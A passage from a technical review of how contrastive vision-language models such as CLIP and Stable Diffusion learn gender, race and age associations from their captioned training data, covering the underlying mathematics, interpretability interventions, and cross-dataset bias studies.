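The PMI between a woman's image and "nurse" is then ln(0.90/0.45), or 0.693. For a man's image it is ln(0.10/0.55), or −1.705. Multiplying the gap of about 2.40 by a temperature of 0.01 gives a difference in cosine similarity of about 0.024.

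That difference is small on a scale from −1 to 1, but the model divides it by the temperature when it calculates probabilities, which gives 2.40, and *e* to the power of 2.40 is about 11. If two photographs differ only in the person's gender, the ideal model therefore gives odds of 11 to 1 that the caption belongs to the photograph of the woman.

A search ranking doesn't use the temperature, since only the order of the similarities matters. The gap of 0.024 is important here if it is large compared with the other differences between photographs. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of men and women, and similarity to "nurse" also varies within each group for reasons unrelated to gender, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. A random woman's photograph would then rank above a random man's about 80% of the time. Women would make up about 91% of the highest-ranked tenth,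 which is where people look. A gap of this size could also decide whether a pair passes a filter like LAION-400M's, which has a cut-off of 0.3.

The calculation assumes that gender is the only information in the photograph. Real photographs also show clothes and surroundings, and in the ideal solution gender matters only if it helps predict the caption beyond what these already do. If the word "nurse" appears in captions for 60% of the women in scrubs but only 30% of the men in scrubs, the PMI gap for people in scrubs is ln 2, or 0.69, and the cosine gap is 0.007. If captions used the word equally often for both, there would be no gap, even if far more women than men wore scrubs. Counting how often women appear with a word can therefore predict a model's association only roughly, which may be one reason such counts left 30 to 40% of the variation in CLIP's gender bias unexplained.

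### How real training differs from the ideal

The derivation assumes that the model can learn the true probabilities, which would take unlimited data. In a real collection, most images appear once, with one caption. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2025) proves that with finite data and an adjustable temperature, the sigmoid loss can approach zero whenever every real pair has a higher similarity than every mismatched one. CLIP's type of loss has a similar property, except that it compares each real pair only with mismatched pairs that contain the same image. Many arrangements of embeddings satisfy these conditions, and they need not follow PMI. In principle, a model could memorise which caption goes with which image and learn nothing general about nurses.

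This result means that CLIP isn't guaranteed to match PMI, but it doesn't show that CLIP departs far from it. The proof assumes encoders flexible enough to place every embedding anywhere. CLIP's encoders process 400 million pairs with a limited set of shared parameters, so learning general patterns lowers the loss more easily than memorising each pair. Radford and colleagues did not consider overfitting a major concern at this scale. Their lower limit on the temperature also prevents the loss from reaching zero.

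Training also assumes that every other caption in the batch is unrelated to the image, even one that describes it well. Zhai and colleagues call this assumption "noisy and imperfect". If the captions are random draws, it does not change the ideal solution, because *P(y)* already includes the captions that fit. It can still disrupt training when many captions are nearly interchangeable. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) describes this problem for chest X-rays and their written reports. With the sigmoid loss, the model's performance rose early and then fell when batches held 128 pairs, and it dropped almost to chance when they held 1,024. Training became stable when the researchers gave the model credit for other reports that were compatible with an image. Web captions are more varied than X-ray reports, so the problem is probably milder for CLIP.

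The formula's probabilities are also those of the training collection, which differ from the web's because OpenAI limited the number of pairs per search term and other developers applied filters.

Finally, the embeddings have too few dimensions to match every PMI value. Uesaka and colleagues show that with *d* dimensions, the table of similarities can have a rank of at most *d* + 1, including the constant. The rank is the number of rows that are not combinations of other rows, and an exact PMI table could have a rank as high as the number of distinct images or captions. According to Bangachev and colleagues, SigLIP 2, a newer Google model, has about 1,000 dimensions for about 10 billion pairs. The model therefore has to compress what it learns, mostly by giving similar embeddings to things that appear in similar contexts.

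### Associations through related words

Because of this compression, a word can become associated with women even if it never appeared with a picture of a woman. For example, "phlebotomist", a person who draws blood, might appear only in captions for pictures of needles, tubes and gloved hands. "Nurse" appears with many of the same objects, so training places the two words close together. Images of women are closer to "nurse" than images of men are, so they will usually be closer to "phlebotomist" too.

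The size of the effect follows from geometry. Let *g* be the average embedding of women's images minus that of men's. The gender gap for a word with embedding *v* is the product *g · v*. If the embedding for "phlebotomist" is 0.8 times the embedding for "nurse" plus a remainder unrelated to gender, its gap is 0.8 times the 0.024 gap for "nurse", or about 0.019. At a temperature of 0.01, this still means odds of almost 7 to 1 in favour of a woman's image. A researcher would not find the cause in the captions that contain "phlebotomist", and deleting those captions might strengthen the association, since the model would have less information to distinguish the word from "nurse".

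Related examples can also weaken an association. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) analyses a simplified contrastive model with linear encoders. In one of its examples, every picture in the category "tree" shows green leaves, but a picture of a wolf has a bare tree in the background. If the wolf's caption mentions the tree, the model can learn that trees don't need leaves. Similarly, a caption about a football crowd that mentions a male nurse could weaken the link between nurses and women. This works only if captions include such details. Xue and colleagues found that this benefit disappears when captions are just category labels, and people often leave out what seems obvious or unimportant.

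In the simplified linear model, the similarity between an image and a text is a sum over all combinations of an image feature and a text feature. Each combination is weighted by the covariance of the two features in the training data, a measure of how much they vary together. Associations in this model therefore also come from co-occurrence, but covariance is small for any rare word, whereas PMI does not depend on how common a word is. If real models behave partly like the linear one, they should have weaker associations for rare words than PMI implies.

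### One caption for everyone in the picture

A contrastive model compares one embedding for the whole image with one for the whole caption. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) describes how SigLIP's encoder, for example, processes many small patches of the image and then combines them into a single vector. Nothing in the loss links a particular word to a particular person. If a photograph shows a male surgeon operating on a woman, training moves the embedding of the caption "surgeon at work" closer to an image embedding that represents the surgeon, the woman, the lamp and the green sheets together.

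Over many image-text pairs, the model can partly separate things that appear together in a single image. For example, surgical gowns appear repeatedly with "surgeon", while the patients vary. But more captions can't separate things that always appear together. Photographs of births always include a woman, so "obstetrician" would become associated with women even if every obstetrician in the collection were a man.

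For this reason, counting how often women appear anywhere in images whose captions contain a given word, as Girrbach and colleagues did, is a sensible way to study contrastive training, though it does not reliably show whom the captions describe.

### Predicting the words instead

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a model to predict the words of each caption, in order, from the image. It learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection, three times more slowly than a simpler system that predicted which words a caption contained, regardless of order. Replacing that system's prediction task with contrastive matching made learning another four times faster.

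Training pushes a model that predicts words toward *P(y|x)*, the probability of a word given the image, and a contrastive model toward that probability divided by the word's overall frequency. The division doesn't affect which of two images fits "nurse" better, because the frequency of "nurse" is the same for both and cancels out. In the earlier example, the logarithms of these values for a woman's and a man's image would ideally differ by 2.40 in both models.

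The predictive and contrastive models differ when several words compete for one image. Suppose that "singer" occurs in 1% of captions, equally often for men and women, and "nurse" in 0.1%. For an image of a woman, the probability of "singer" is still 1%, but that of "nurse" doubles to 0.2%. The predictive model would favour "singer" by five to one, while the contrastive model would favour "nurse" by two to one, because the contrastive loss rewards words that are distinctive of a group over words that are common for everyone. Since stereotypes often consist of distinctive traits, a contrastive model may produce them more readily when it chooses among labels, although real models could deviate from both ideals.

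A model that writes captions word by word can also learn associations from the text alone, such as that "she" often follows "nurse". CLIP's text encoder isn't trained to predict the next word, so its training doesn't directly reward learning this pattern.

### Gender in CLIP's attention heads

If training builds associations into the embeddings, researchers should be able to find the parts of the network that carry them. Yasser and colleagues looked for attention heads whose output for pictures of an occupation pointed towards a gender as well as the occupation. They compared each head's average output with the text embeddings of words like "woman", "man" and "nurse". They identified four heads, all in the last three of the 24 layers, and replaced the heads' outputs with averages.

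With all four heads replaced, the model labelled 55.3% of the female doctors "nurse", compared with 60.9% when only the most influential head was replaced and 78.2% originally. The share labelled "doctor" rose from 13.4% to 29.6%. The labels for male doctors hardly changed. But the average effect across occupations was small. Yasser and colleagues measured it with Cramér's *V*, which is 0 if the labels do not depend on gender and 1 if they depend on it completely. For the occupations with a significant gender difference, the average fell from 0.381 to 0.362, so about 95% of the measured bias remained. Replacing four random heads from the same layers left *V* unchanged on average, so the chosen heads do carry information about gender. However, the researchers selected those heads using thresholds tuned on the same measure, which could exaggerate the effect.

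The intervention reduced errors overall, but accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4 percentage points. The same method found three heads for age, but removing their specific output made almost no difference. Information about age may be spread more widely through the network, or the method may be worse at finding it.

### Sparse features

An attention head can carry many kinds of information at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network meant to separate them by rewriting an embedding as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active for any one input. In *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained such networks on the outputs of CLIP's encoders. For each group, they found the features that responded to at least 90% of its members but not to other groups, and picked the most strongly active one. They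 then switched these features off, rebuilt the embedding and mixed it with the original.

In one version of CLIP, switching off image features for age reduced the unevenness of age groups among the top 1,000 search results to 72.7, compared with 90.1 after switching off random features. For race, the figures were 43.5 and 57.6, so the chosen features contributed to the unevenness in both cases.

The results for gender are much less convincing. Switching off the gender features in the image encoder gave a score of 10.5, and switching off random features gave 10.6. So most of the improvement over the original model seems to come from passing the embeddings through the autoencoder, which also discards other information. Both scores are for rebuilt embeddings with none of the original mixed in, and with these embeddings, accuracy on an easy image-classification test fell from 99.5% to 59.1%.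 An and colleagues found that gender features in the text encoder were more specific and had almost no effect on age bias.

The features also depend on the images used to find them. When the autoencoder was trained on photographs of celebrities, a feature for women also responded to hairstyle. Kaushik (2026) notes in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* that standard sparse autoencoders tend to find features in CLIP that are active only for images or only for text. A feature that responds to pictures of women may therefore not connect them with any word.

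### Location and origin

These interventions show that a part of the finished network affects its output, but they don't reliably show where to intervene to reduce a bias. In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the activity of individual layers in multimodal language models and measured how much the answers changed. For six layers of one LLaVA model, they compared this sensitivity with how much bias an intervention at the same layer removed. The correlation was only 0.33, though six layers are too few to estimate it precisely. Intervening at the layer with the second-largest sensitivity removed almost no bias, which is a clear counterexample to the assumption that intervening at a sensitive layer will reduce bias.

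It is even harder to use an association's location in the model to infer how training produced it. The attention head that leads CLIP to confuse female doctors with nurses could have developed because the word "nurse" appeared with images of women, because related words appeared with them, or because photographs of nurses and of women shared visual features absent from the captions. Replacing the head's output would have the same effect in each case.

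Demographic information can also enter an encoder without captions. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) studied SteerViT, a system in which a text prompt directs an image encoder's attention, and found the same two racial biases in all seven released versions. Some versions use encoders that first learned from images alone, and others use SigLIP encoders that learned from image-text pairs. The biases therefore don't depend on one particular kind of pretraining, but this doesn't prove that they came from images, because the text-based steering may have added them later.

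Tracing an association to captions requires comparing models trained on different captions. Ideally, researchers would set women's share of the "nurse" images to several levels and check whether the gap changes as the PMI formula predicts.

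## How well do the training data predict a model's associations?

Researchers have looked for a match between training data and models in two ways. Some check whether the words that accompany women in one model's training captions are also the words the model associates most closely with women. Others compare many trained models to see whether their biases vary with their training data. Both approaches have found a connection, but neither involves changing the data, so neither tests whether a model's associations come from its data.

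Hamidieh and colleagues' count of "nurse" and "CEO" captions, which they call a proof of concept, was an early, small version of the word-by-word approach. It covered seven occupations for which CLIP had clear gender stereotypes. The pronoun was female in 72.1% of the captions about maids and 65.7% of those about housekeepers, but in only 32.6% of those about farmers and 32.1% of those about porters, which fits the stereotypes. Because the list contained only occupations on which the model was biased, the comparison could not have found one with lopsided captions but no bias in the model.

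### Gender bias across 2,261 words

Girrbach and colleagues repeated the comparison with far more words. Most were occupations and social roles, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", that Guilbeault and colleagues had studied in Google images. The rest came from a list by Hamidieh and colleagues that includes many adjectives. Girrbach and colleagues dropped words that appeared fewer than 100 times in LAION-400M's captions, which left 2,261 words from the first list and 356 from the second.

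For each word, they collected all the captions that contained it, kept the pairs whose image showed only women or only men, and calculated the share with women. This share is the bias in the data. They measured the model's bias with the single-word version of the embedding association test, using photographs of women and of men. They then drew the straight line that best predicts the model's bias from the bias in the data. The usual measure of how well such a line fits is *R²*:

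$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c (d_c - \hat{d}_c)^2}{\sum_c (d_c - \bar{d})^2}$$

Here $d_c$ is the model's bias for word *c*, $\hat{d}_c$ is the line's prediction and $\bar{d}$ is the average bias over all words. *R²* is 1 if every word lies on the line, and 0 if the line predicts the biases no better than $\bar{d}$ does.

For the longer list, *R²* was 0.71 when the photographs came from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 when they came from two other collections. Twelve CLIP models trained on LAION-400M gave similar results. The fit was worse for the list with many adjectives. Girrbach and colleagues suspect this is because adjectives often describe things other than people (a caption with "rich" may be about chocolate cake).

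Girrbach and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written prompts. They had two versions produce 100 pictures for each word, with prompts like "A picture of a sailor", and counted how many showed women. *R²* was 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for the other. This is almost as high as for CLIP, although Stable Diffusion learned from other parts of the LAION collections, and they only assumed that these parts have a similar mix of people and words.

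The results on a similar connection for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not White. The 60 to 70% figure therefore applies only to gender.

### What a good fit can hide

A high *R²* means that the model ranks and spaces the words much as the data do, but the model can still be more or less biased than the data. Suppose that two image generators produce the following shares of women for three occupations (the numbers are invented).

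| Women in training images | Women in model A's images | Women in model B's images |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 80% | 35% |

*R²* is 1 for both models because each column of results lies on a straight line. But model B mostly draws men even for an occupation whose training images mostly show women.

Many words that appear mainly with women in LAION-400M still led Stable Diffusion to draw mainly men. In CLIP, words that appear about equally with women and men tend to lean male, although the ideal solution of the contrastive loss would make them lean slightly female. LAION-400M has fewer images of women alone than of men alone, so a word split equally between them appears with women more often than chance would predict. One possible reason for the male lean is that CLIP treats men as the default person, as Wolfe and Caliskan found when they gave it the label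 "a photo of a person". A general word like "client" may then end up closer to men regardless of how often it appears with each gender in the training data.

The fit also gets worse within narrow groups of words. Girrbach and colleagues examined 59 crime-related words and 42 personality traits. All the crime words except "felony" leaned male in both the data and the model, as did most of the traits. But within each group, the words that leaned most male in the data were only slightly more likely to lean most male in the model. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to the small number of words. Another likely reason is that words that all lean the same way differ less from one another, which leaves less variation for the counts to predict. The counts can therefore be used to predict that "thief" will lean male in CLIP, but they barely help predict whether it will lean more male than "hacker".

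Even a perfect fit would not prove that CLIP learned its bias from the counted captions, since the same counts predicted Stable Diffusion's biases nearly as well, although it was trained on other collections. Any large sample of web images might predict these biases, since all such samples reflect the same society and habits of photography. Researchers could test this by checking whether Guilbeault and colleagues' ratings of Google images, which cover the same words, predict CLIP's bias as well as the LAION-400M counts do. If they did, the fit would be weak evidence that LAION-400M in particular influenced CLIP's bias.

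### The unexplained third

Part of the remaining variation is probably measurement error. When Girrbach and colleagues kept the model and words the same but changed the test photographs, *R²* ranged from 0.57 to 0.71. The counts are noisy too. A word needed only 100 captions to qualify, and many of those may go with images that show no people or both men and women, so some shares could rest on a few dozen images. A word may also have several meanings, such as "porter", which is both an occupation and a kind of beer.

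The relationship may also not be linear. For the words most strongly associated with men, CLIP's bias rises faster than a straight line predicts, and Stable Diffusion seems to make moderate imbalances more extreme. But fitting a curve (a third-degree polynomial) instead of a line raised *R²* by only one to three percentage points.

Girrbach and colleagues consider indirect co-occurrence, as with "phlebotomist", a more promising explanation, but they have not yet tested how much more it explains. The training method could also matter. Nobody knows yet how much of the unexplained part each of these causes accounts for.

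### Do image generators exaggerate their training data?

Researchers call it bias amplification when a model's output is more stereotyped than its training data. In such cases, the data alone don't seem to explain the result. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) examines whether Stable Diffusion amplifies bias or only appears to.

They generated 500 images for each of 62 occupations with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". For comparison, they took 500 random training captions that mentioned each occupation and looked at the matching images. CLIP sorted the faces in both sets by perceived gender. If *G* is the percentage of women among the generated images and *T* the percentage among the training images, the amplification is:

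$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

For engineers, women made up 25% of the training images but only 10% of the generated ones, an amplification of 15 percentage points. Across all occupations and prompts, amplification averaged 12.57 points.

But on average, 59.5% of the captions explicitly mentioned gender, while none of the prompts did. Caption writers also mention gender more often when it is unexpected. They did so in 68% of the captions for female mechanics and 30% of those for male mechanics. The images whose captions leave gender out are therefore more stereotyped than the rest. Women made up 40% of the engineers in images with gendered captions, but only 10% in images without them. Their share in the generated images was also 10%. The model seems to have learned that an "engineer" with no further description is usually a man.

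Seshadri and colleagues then made the comparison fairer. They removed captions with gendered words, picked the 500 captions for each occupation that were closest in wording to the prompts, or did both. The wording matters partly because the same job title can refer to different jobs. In random captions, "president" may refer to the head of a company or a local business association, but given a short prompt, Stable Diffusion usually draws a head of state. Finally, they used the training captions themselves as prompts.

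| Comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gendered words | 8.66 |
| Captions closest in wording to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Closest captions without gendered words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
| Training captions without gendered words used as prompts | 2.05 |

The figure of 0.68 understates how much Stable Diffusion exaggerates, because many of these captions name the person's gender, and the model drew the right gender for 98.41% of the captions with gendered words. The 2.05 points for captions without such words are a better estimate of how much it exaggerates when prompted with text like its training captions. That is still far below 12.57, so most of the apparent amplification came from the mismatch between prompts and captions.

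However, people who use image generators also write short prompts that don't mention gender, so the pictures they get are still more stereotyped than the training images for the same occupation. Because much of the exaggeration comes from what caption writers leave out, adding more pictures of female engineers might not help much if all their captions read "female engineer".

Some amplification also remains unexplained. With the closest captions and no gendered words, amplification was 1.11 points for the prompt "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of". Small changes in wording could reverse which gender was more common. For attorneys, the portrait prompt produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

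The explanation works less well for words that appear mainly with women in the data but mainly with men in Stable Diffusion's images. Caption writers mark the unexpected gender, so images captioned just "nurse" should show even more women than those whose captions also state a gender, and the model should generate more women too. Seshadri and colleagues left out occupations that switched direction between training and generation, so their average doesn't include these cases. They also note that Stable Diffusion interprets prompts with CLIP's text encoder, which OpenAI had already trained on its own unpublished data. Some of the shift towards men could have come from that encoder.

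### Differences between 131 models

If pretraining data shape a model's associations, models that learned from different collections should differ. Ghate and colleagues tested this on the 131 CLIP models and 26 embedding association tests described earlier. The models came from 26 training datasets and ranged from 102 million to 5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Ghate and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the effect size *d* from several features of the model at once:

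$$d = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(\text{parameters}) + \beta_2\,\text{architecture} + \beta_3\,\text{dataset} + \beta_4 \log(\text{dataset size}) + \text{test-specific terms}$$

The last terms account for some tests producing larger effects than others. The baseline dataset was CC12M, a collection of 12 million pairs whose creators had replaced people's names with the token "[PERSON]". Ghate and colleagues expected it to lead to the least bias. A coefficient of 0.3 for another dataset means that models trained on it scored, on average, 0.3 higher on *d* than models trained on CC12M with the same other features.

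| Dataset family | Coefficient relative to CC12M |
|---|---|
| DFN | 0.608 |
| CommonPool | 0.399 |
| Merged-2B | 0.396 |
| WebLI | 0.387 |
| DataComp | 0.360 |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 0.351 |
| LAION | 0.333 |
| MetaCLIP | 0.314 |

All eight were statistically significant, while the architecture, number of parameters and dataset size were not. Ghate and colleagues conclude that the choice of dataset is the most important predictor of intrinsic bias. They also conclude that filtering makes bias worse, since DFN's creators used a neural network to select the pairs they judged to be high quality.

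Most of the datasets differ only slightly, though, with seven of the eight coefficients between 0.314 and 0.399. The main contrasts are between DFN and the rest, and between the large collections and CC12M. The other family without a clear increase over CC12M was YFCC15M, which has just 15 million pairs. Because two of the smallest datasets had the lowest bias, the regression can't easily separate the effects of a dataset's content and size. Ghate and colleagues' finding that size has no significant effect is therefore weak evidence that size doesn't matter.

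Each dataset also tends to come with its own training recipe. Google used WebLI for its SigLIP models, which have a different loss. The Merged-2B models started from an image encoder that had already been trained, and only OpenAI trained models on its 400 million pairs. A dataset's coefficient can include the effects of these choices. The lack of an effect for architecture is also less informative than it seems, since 114 of the 131 models used the same general type of image encoder, a transformer.

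The mix of people in CC12M does not seem to explain its low score. Girrbach and colleagues ran their gender and race classifiers on the dataset and found proportions much like those in LAION-400M, with slightly more White people. If the data are responsible for the lower bias, the cause must be something else, such as what the captions contain. Ghate and colleagues suggest that removing names may have helped, but they did not test this.

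The regression also combines quite different associations. It counts associating flowers with pleasantness as bias, just as it does for young people, and eight of the 26 tests concern flowers and insects or instruments and weapons. These had by far the largest effects, averaging 1.34 for flowers and insects and 1.49 for instruments and weapons. The social tests averaged 0.36 for gender, 0.25 for race and 0.007 for age. The non-social tests also raise the overall share of results in the human direction, which is 78.86%. But even if all the non-social results were in that direction, about 69% of the social results would have to be too, well above the 50% expected by chance.

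The standard deviation for age was 0.74, so many models had strong age associations, but in opposite directions that cancelled out in the average. Images tended to link older people with pleasantness, while text tended to link younger people with it. The regression used the signed value of *d*, so a dataset with a high coefficient makes models more similar to people on average, but doesn't necessarily make their social associations stronger. A model that strongly favours men would lower its dataset's coefficient, because people on average associate women with pleasantness more than they do men.

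DFN's high coefficient could partly reflect better recognition of flowers and weapons, because data filtered for quality produce more accurate models. More accurate models had much stronger associations for flowers (correlations of 0.44 to 0.69 with performance on 35 image tasks) and for instruments (0.71 to 0.82). For race, the only significant correlation was 0.35, in tests with images alone. For gender, the significant correlations were negative, because the associations of more accurate models shifted towards men. A regression on the 18 social tests alone would show how much of DFN's coefficient comes from better recognition of flowers and weapons.

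### Does more data reduce bias?

Berg, Hall and colleagues reported in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) that models trained on larger datasets were less biased. They had nine models search the FairFace photographs for phrases like "a photo of a good person" or "a photo of a criminal person" and examined the top 1,000 results. Their main measure was the natural logarithm of how over-represented the most favoured gender was. It averaged 0.20 for OpenAI's four models, which were trained on 400 million pairs, 0.24 for four models trained on 15 million pairs from Flickr, and 0.29 for one model trained on about 5.6 million images and videos. In a collection with equal numbers of women and men, one gender would fill about 61%, 63% and 67% of the results, respectively.

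The trend is weak and is based on only three data sources. Two of the four Flickr models were also trained on a task that used only images. They scored 0.231 and 0.206, nearly the same as OpenAI's models with the same encoder designs (0.233 and 0.202), despite having less than a twentieth of the data. On a second measure, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, one of these two Flickr models was the least biased of all nine models. Dataset size may have had some effect, but the data source and the training task could explain the differences just as well.

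Berg and colleagues also criticised the embedding association test because they found that its effect size varied too much with the model's architecture, the set of photographs and even small changes in wording. Ghate and colleagues, who rely on this test, tried to make it more stable by choosing words and images that people had rated for pleasantness. This reduced the variance by 34% in tests that used only text, but by just 4.8% overall. The two studies disagree about scale partly because Berg and colleagues counted who appears in search results for descriptions of character, while Ghate and colleagues measured how strongly whole groups are associated with pleasant and unpleasant concepts.

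A fairer test of scale compares models of the same type trained on smaller and larger samples from one source. In *A Comprehensive Social Bias Audit of Contrastive Vision–Language Models*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) compared models trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B, in two encoder sizes. They measured how unevenly each model assigned labels about crime, warmth, and drive or competence to faces of different groups. With the smaller encoder, one gender's rate of crime labels on FairFace was about 1.5 times the other's after training on LAION-400M and about 2.1 times after training on LAION-2B (gaps of 0.45 and 1.07).

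Al Sahili and colleagues' table shows bias increasing with more data in only 14 of 24 comparisons, although they write that every measure of bias got worse. That is close to what chance would produce. The comparisons between the two datasets cover two encoders, two collections of faces, and three kinds of labels for both gender and race. With the larger encoder and one collection of faces, for instance, the gender gap in crime labels fell from 3.10 to 1.24. The table is weak evidence that more data increase bias, though it gives no good reason to think that they reduce it.

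Their conclusion about the source of the data is no more secure. The published version, *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025), concludes that replacing OpenAI's data with LAION data of the same size improves gender fairness but increases racial skew. In the earlier table, the larger LAION model had a much bigger gender gap in crime labels on FairFace than OpenAI's model (2.18 against 0.23), but a smaller racial gap. Hamidieh and colleagues also found this opposite pattern. Among the four CLIP models they compared, the one trained on LAION-2B was the most biased by gender and the least by race, though it had a larger encoder than the others. Which dataset looks fairer seems to depend on the encoder and the test.

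A 2024 audit by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, which Girrbach and colleagues summarise, likewise found that moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B had mixed effects. The larger dataset made models less likely to label people as animals. In some large models, it also raised the probability of labelling Black men as criminals by 65% and Latino men by 69%, but this probability fell in some smaller models.

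*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), the largest test of this kind, compares the same SigLIP model after training on 10 billion and on 100 billion pairs. The additional data did not reduce the model's association between gender and occupation, but did narrow the differences in accuracy between groups. More data may therefore improve how well a model recognises people without changing what it associates with them.

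This is roughly what one would expect from the mathematics of contrastive training. PMI depends on proportions, so if a collection grows tenfold and women still appear in 90% of the "nurse" images, the PMI gap stays the same. More data should change an association only if the new pairs have different proportions or if the model had too few examples to learn the original proportions. The evidence from models trained on a single source fits this account better than it fits steady improvement or decline as the data grow.

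### Can filtered data be both better and worse?

The DFN datasets had the highest intrinsic bias in Ghate and colleagues' regression, but one of them was among the best in a study of a different kind of bias. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models on their use of shortcuts, features that usually go with the right answer but don't determine it. In one test, the models had to decide whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. Gender is a shortcut here because most of the blond celebrities are women. In another, they had to tell city cars from country cars in composite pictures, where the background and a nearby object (such as a traffic light or a cow) could mislead them.

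The measure was worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy for the group it handles worst. In the hair test, that group is usually blond men. In Yasser and colleagues' test of doctors and nurses, worst-group accuracy would be at most 13.4%, the accuracy for female doctors. The table lists average results for some of the datasets, along with accuracy on ImageNet.

| Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Worst group, hair | Worst group, cars |
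|---|---|---|---|
| DFN-5B | 83.4% | 86.2% | 77.0% |
| DFNDR-2B | 78.4% | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| DFN-2B | 79.9% | 73.3% | 62.8% |
| LAION-2B | 71.8% | 76.0% | 62.2% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 75.0% | 77.7% | 54.1% |
| DataComp-1B | 77.3% | 81.1% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool-1B | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |

Sarridis and colleagues emphasise a gap of 25 percentage points in the car test between DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, and CommonCrawl-2.5B, an unfiltered one of similar size, and attribute it to curation alone. That claim is too strong, because the developers of the MobileCLIP2 models, who created DFNDR-2B, combined filtering with a special training method, which may also have contributed to the gap. In the hair test, the one that involves people, results for the two datasets were practically equal.

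Other pairs of datasets lead to different conclusions. DataComp-1B is a filtered selection from the same web data as CommonPool. Models trained on it did far better in the hair test than models trained on CommonPool-1B, but no better in the car test. The CommonPool-1B models recognised only 54.0% of the ImageNet pictures correctly, so their poor hair results may reflect weak recognition in general more than a reliance on gender. Models trained on DFN-2B did no better than those trained on LAION-2B in the hair test and barely better in the car test. Curated data seem to reduce reliance on shortcuts in some cases, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

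Dataset size predicted worst-group accuracy more consistently than the number of parameters did. Its rank correlation with that accuracy was 0.57 for hair and 0.41 for cars, compared with 0.48 and 0.05 for the number of parameters. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in encoder size, the larger ones did better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 cases but worse on the hair test in 16. Their study has no such controlled comparison for dataset size, so newer and better training methods may account for part of the apparent benefit of larger datasets.

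These results are compatible with those of Ghate and colleagues because the hair test has a correct answer that is visible in the picture. A model that gets better at recognising hair will make fewer mistakes about blond men, even if it still associates blond hair with women. Across the 194 models, accuracy on ImageNet had a rank correlation of 0.68 with worst-group accuracy in the hair test. By contrast, nothing in a photograph of a man or a woman determines how close it should be to the word "joyful". Better recognition can't correct an association between gender and that word, and may strengthen it, since the model can distinguish the groups more reliably.

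Filtering for quality could therefore reduce errors about individuals while leaving associations between groups and concepts unchanged or strengthening them. Worst-group accuracy is the more relevant measure for a system that labels photographs of doctors. A model's associations matter more for a search engine that ranks faces for "a trustworthy person", where no face is the right answer. Good results in the hair test would offer little reassurance about such a search engine.

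## Does a model need captions to learn human impressions of faces and scenes?

A photograph doesn't show whether someone is trustworthy, but people judge character from faces anyway. Their judgements are usually inaccurate, though they often agree about who looks honest. Some vision-language models make similar judgements. Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o reliably judged competence and trustworthiness from faces.

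A model could learn human impressions of faces and scenes from captions. If web authors write "a trusted adviser" beside pictures of smiling people in suits, a model can learn to connect those words with smiles and suits. But images alone may be enough to learn some of these impressions. A model trained without captions might still represent smiling faces as similar to other cheerful pictures.

### Facial impressions in 43 CLIP models

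*Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely 43 CLIP models' judgements of faces match people's. The human judgements came from One Million Impressions, a set of 1,004 computer-generated faces. At least 30 people had rated each face on 34 attributes, from age and hair colour to traits that can't be seen in a face.

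For most attributes, Wolfe and colleagues wrote two opposite descriptions, such as "a photo of someone who is trustworthy" and "a photo of someone who is devious". A face's score was its similarity to the first description minus its similarity to the second. They then used rank correlation to compare the models' ranking of the faces with the ranking by average human rating, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They did not adjust the models to fit these ratings.

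Twenty-seven of the models are well suited to studying the effect of the amount of data. They combine three encoder designs, three lengths of training and three sizes of LAION dataset. The table gives the average correlation with human impressions for some of the attributes.

| Attribute | 80 million pairs | 400 million pairs | 2 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Age | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
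| Attractive | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gay | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Dominant | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| White | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Wolfe and colleagues conclude that human-like impressions of invisible traits, such as trustworthiness and sexuality, emerge only with the largest dataset, which has 2 billion pairs. This holds fairly well for trustworthiness, but the correlation for sexuality was already 0.41 with 400 million pairs, and the correlation for "smart" was no higher with 2 billion. Models trained on the same amount of data also differed a lot. The best of the nine models trained on 400 million pairs reached 0.35 for trustworthiness, about the average for models trained on 2 billion pairs.

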